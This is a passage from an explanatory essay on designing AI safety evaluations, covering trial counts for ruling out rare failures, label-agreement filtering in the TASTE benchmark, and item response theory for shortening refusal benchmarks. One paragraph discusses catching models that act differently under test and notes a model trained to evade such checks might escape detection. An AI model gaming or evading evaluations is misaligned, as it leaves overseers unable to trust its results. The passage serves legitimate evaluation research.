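On DICES-350, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings with 40 per item in the later simulation, compared with 1,000 ratings with one per item in the earlier one. Tracking the raters doesn't explain the change, since the budget was the same without tracking. The recommended split evidently depends a good deal on how the simulator works, so a team would do better to estimate the variances from its own pilot than to copy another study's K.

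Collecting repeated answers from the model uses up budget too. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, in tests of Llama 3.1 8B, one answer per prompt matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95% of the time. That improvement matters if the team wants to know which prompts are dangerous. For estimating an overall rate, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget, for the same reason that new items help more than extra raters.

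### Ruling out a rare failure

An error of one percentage point is fine for a model that fails 5% of the time, but useless for a failure that should almost never happen. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 3 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

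*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the number of trials needed on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Its example is a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would fail once in 100 trials, this regulator needs at least 915 trials without a failure. The number rises to 92,097 if it would fail once in 10,000. A simpler calculation with the same odds gives about half as many, but in both, a failure that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials.

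At the price Han and Kim paid, a judge model could grade 100,000 answers for about $180, and people could review the answers it flagged. The failures it misses are the bigger problem. If it detects only 60% of real failures, 100,000 trials without a flag put the upper limit on the failure rate at 5 in 100,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 for a judge that detects every failure.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials by oversampling the inputs most likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to compensate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this method on school mathematics problems and could distinguish a model that failed 0.025% of the time from one that failed 0.061% of the time. It reduced the number of trials most where failures were concentrated in a few kinds of input. Evaluators can't know in advance whether dangerous answers are as concentrated as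 arithmetic mistakes.

All these limits apply only to trials like those in the sample. A model's safe answers to a hundred thousand clumsy requests for poison recipes are little evidence of how it would answer a skilled request.

### Buying agreement with coverage

A team can also spend its money on fewer, more accurate labels. One example is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This is a test of research judgement rather than harmful behaviour, but the labelling problem is the same, since nobody can look up the right answer.

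Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Each researcher scored alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, then revised the scores and stated how confident they were. The team kept a pair of proposals if, after the discussion, one researcher scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. It also capped how often a proposal could appear, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs.

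This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the gold label an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. Before any discussion or filtering, agreement had been 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from filtering for strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before the discussion and 49% after it. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but with about 70 comparisons at each stage, this increase could easily be chance. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, so filtering discarded more than four-fifths of the data.

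If all disagreement were error, this trade would be worthwhile. For two equally accurate researchers who make independent mistakes, the agreement formula used earlier for judges implies that the useful information in a label is proportional to the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. That difference is 0.54 at 77% agreement and 0.06 at 53%, so 92 filtered pairs would contain about as much useful information as 830 unfiltered ones.

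But some of the disagreement was about substance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Filtering for confidence and large gaps removes the differences of opinion along with the misreadings, and leaves only the easy calls. A model could do well on those and still give poor advice on close decisions, where people most want help.

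The small size also makes the results less precise. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and each model's margin of error is roughly ten points. That is enough precision to show that models trail the researchers, but barely enough to rank the models.

Dropping contested items from a safety test can hide a difference between two models. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, and raters agree that 700 are safe and 100 are unsafe but split evenly on the other 200. Without the contested replies, the unsafe rate is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. With them, it could be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on the rule for split votes. A second model with 125 clearly unsafe replies out of 1,000 and no contested ones would also score 12.5% under the first method.

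A discussion stage is better used to separate misreadings from real disagreements. Items with real disagreement can then form a separate set, reported alongside the main score.

### Ten prompts in place of three hundred

Running existing tests more cheaply could free up some of the money for extra coverage. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who answered different questions. Here the pupils are language models and the questions are test prompts.

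The method gives each model a position θ on a scale, and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the model passes half the time. The discrimination says how sharply the chance of passing changes around that point. How much a prompt reveals about a model is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

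For a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0, the information is 1 for a model at θ = 0 and about 0.01 for a model at θ = 3. The second model passes 99.8% of the time, so running the prompt on it is nearly a waste of money.

An adaptive test makes use of this in four steps:

1. Fit a and b for every prompt, using models that have already taken the full benchmark.
2. Start the new model with a rough guess at θ and give it the most informative prompt for that guess.
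3. Update the guess from the answer.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough, then predict the full score from it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the prompts on three-quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough for good estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. The errors were 18% to 34% smaller than with ten random prompts, and the model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. HarmBench has 296 usable prompts and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318, so the short tests use 97% to 99% fewer prompts.

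The advantage over random selection faded quickly. With 50 prompts, a random sample did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A team that doesn't want to fit a statistical model can therefore get most of the saving by running 50 random prompts.

Neither kind of short test widens coverage. Ten prompts can stand in for 296 because past models that failed one kind of prompt usually failed the others, and the method relies on the new model following the same pattern. If a new model were safe on everything in a 296-prompt benchmark except nine prompts about self-harm, ten random prompts would miss all nine about 73% of the time. An adaptive test could miss them too, because it chooses prompts by how well they separated earlier models. No selection can cover a subject that the full benchmark lacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a short test doesn't show that the benchmark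 predicts safety in deployment, or that the same prompts will stay informative for future models.

Their analysis also shows that eight benchmarks can overlap considerably. Three underlying factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89, so a team that runs both is largely measuring the same thing twice. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging many refusal benchmarks therefore rewards a model for refusing more requests of all kinds. Before adding a benchmark, a team can check whether the benchmarks it already runs predict the new one's scores.

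The same statistics can reveal a model that behaves oddly under test. The researchers instructed models to be extremely cautious, either on every prompt or only on some, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this caught at least 80% of the cases where models were cautious on only some prompts. It caught only 35% of the cases where they were cautious on every prompt, because such a model looks like an ordinary cautious one. Comparing the models with their own earlier results caught most of the rest. These models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

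Fitted models of this kind can also help with label quality. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used them to flag suspicious gold labels. One flagged item was the question of why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer labelled as better gave an invented slang meaning from hip-hop culture, while the other called the comparison nonsensical and possibly offensive.

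### Errors that more ratings don't reduce

Unrealistic prompts, missing subjects and a mistaken policy all push the score in one direction, however many ratings the team collects. Statisticians call this bias, and it combines with random error as follows:

typical error = √(bias² + variance)

If a score is 5 points too low because the prompts don't resemble real use, cutting the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.0 reduces the typical error only from 5.4 points to 5.1. Halving the 5-point bias instead would reduce it to 3.3.

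A team can calculate its standard error from its own data, but it needs other data to find its bias. It could spend a tenth of the budget on having experts relabel 100 items and on running the model on 100 real conversations to compare with 100 written prompts. Samples this small can detect only large gaps, but those are the best reason to reallocate the budget.

Developers who publish guidance mostly recommend some work on each of label quality, coverage and realism. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, taking into account how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. Anthropic uses these tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. It also acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that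 people built.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, is more specific and suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-turn tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. If a model had no failures on these tests, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.3% and 3% respectively. Tests of this size can detect common faults but are far too small to rule out rare ones.

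For labels, Anthropic asks evaluators to check graders against human experts, report the agreement, and break results down by severity. For coverage, it asks them to test for both harmful answers and needless refusals, and to include regional differences in slang and crisis services. For realism, it recommends conversations in which the risk builds up, and testing through the product that users have, since results from a developer interface may not hold for a consumer chatbot. It also tells evaluators to avoid ambiguous items, which is good advice for badly written prompts but, if followed too literally, would remove the kind of disputed cases that TASTE's filter excluded.

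Few grant recipients could do all of this well for $50,000, so they would have to start from what the score is for. A company checking its own policy can use one trained rater on most items and put the savings into more prompts. For a disputed social harm, it needs many raters and may have to accept fewer items. The table matches five common purposes to the methods that suit them:

| Purpose | Source of labels | Test material | Main weakness |
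|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Experts applying the written policy, or a judge model with rubrics they have checked | Many written prompts for each rule, including harmless lookalikes | A model can comply perfectly with a bad policy |
| Contested social harm | Ten or more raters from each relevant group, with every vote kept | Fewer items, including disputed ones | Somebody must choose the groups and the cutoff |
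| Severe misuse | Specialists with detailed criteria, or task success in an uplift study | The strongest credible attacks, kept private | Gives no rate for ordinary use and can't rule out untried attacks |
| Rates in use | A judge model, corrected with a random human sample by prediction-powered inference | Recent real conversations, replayed through deployment simulation | Misses very rare harms and new uses, and outsiders lack the data |
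| Comparing models in a new language | A judge model that detects known differences in safety, plus a sample read by local experts | Scenarios written locally, in that language | Can rank the candidates without showing that any is safe enough |
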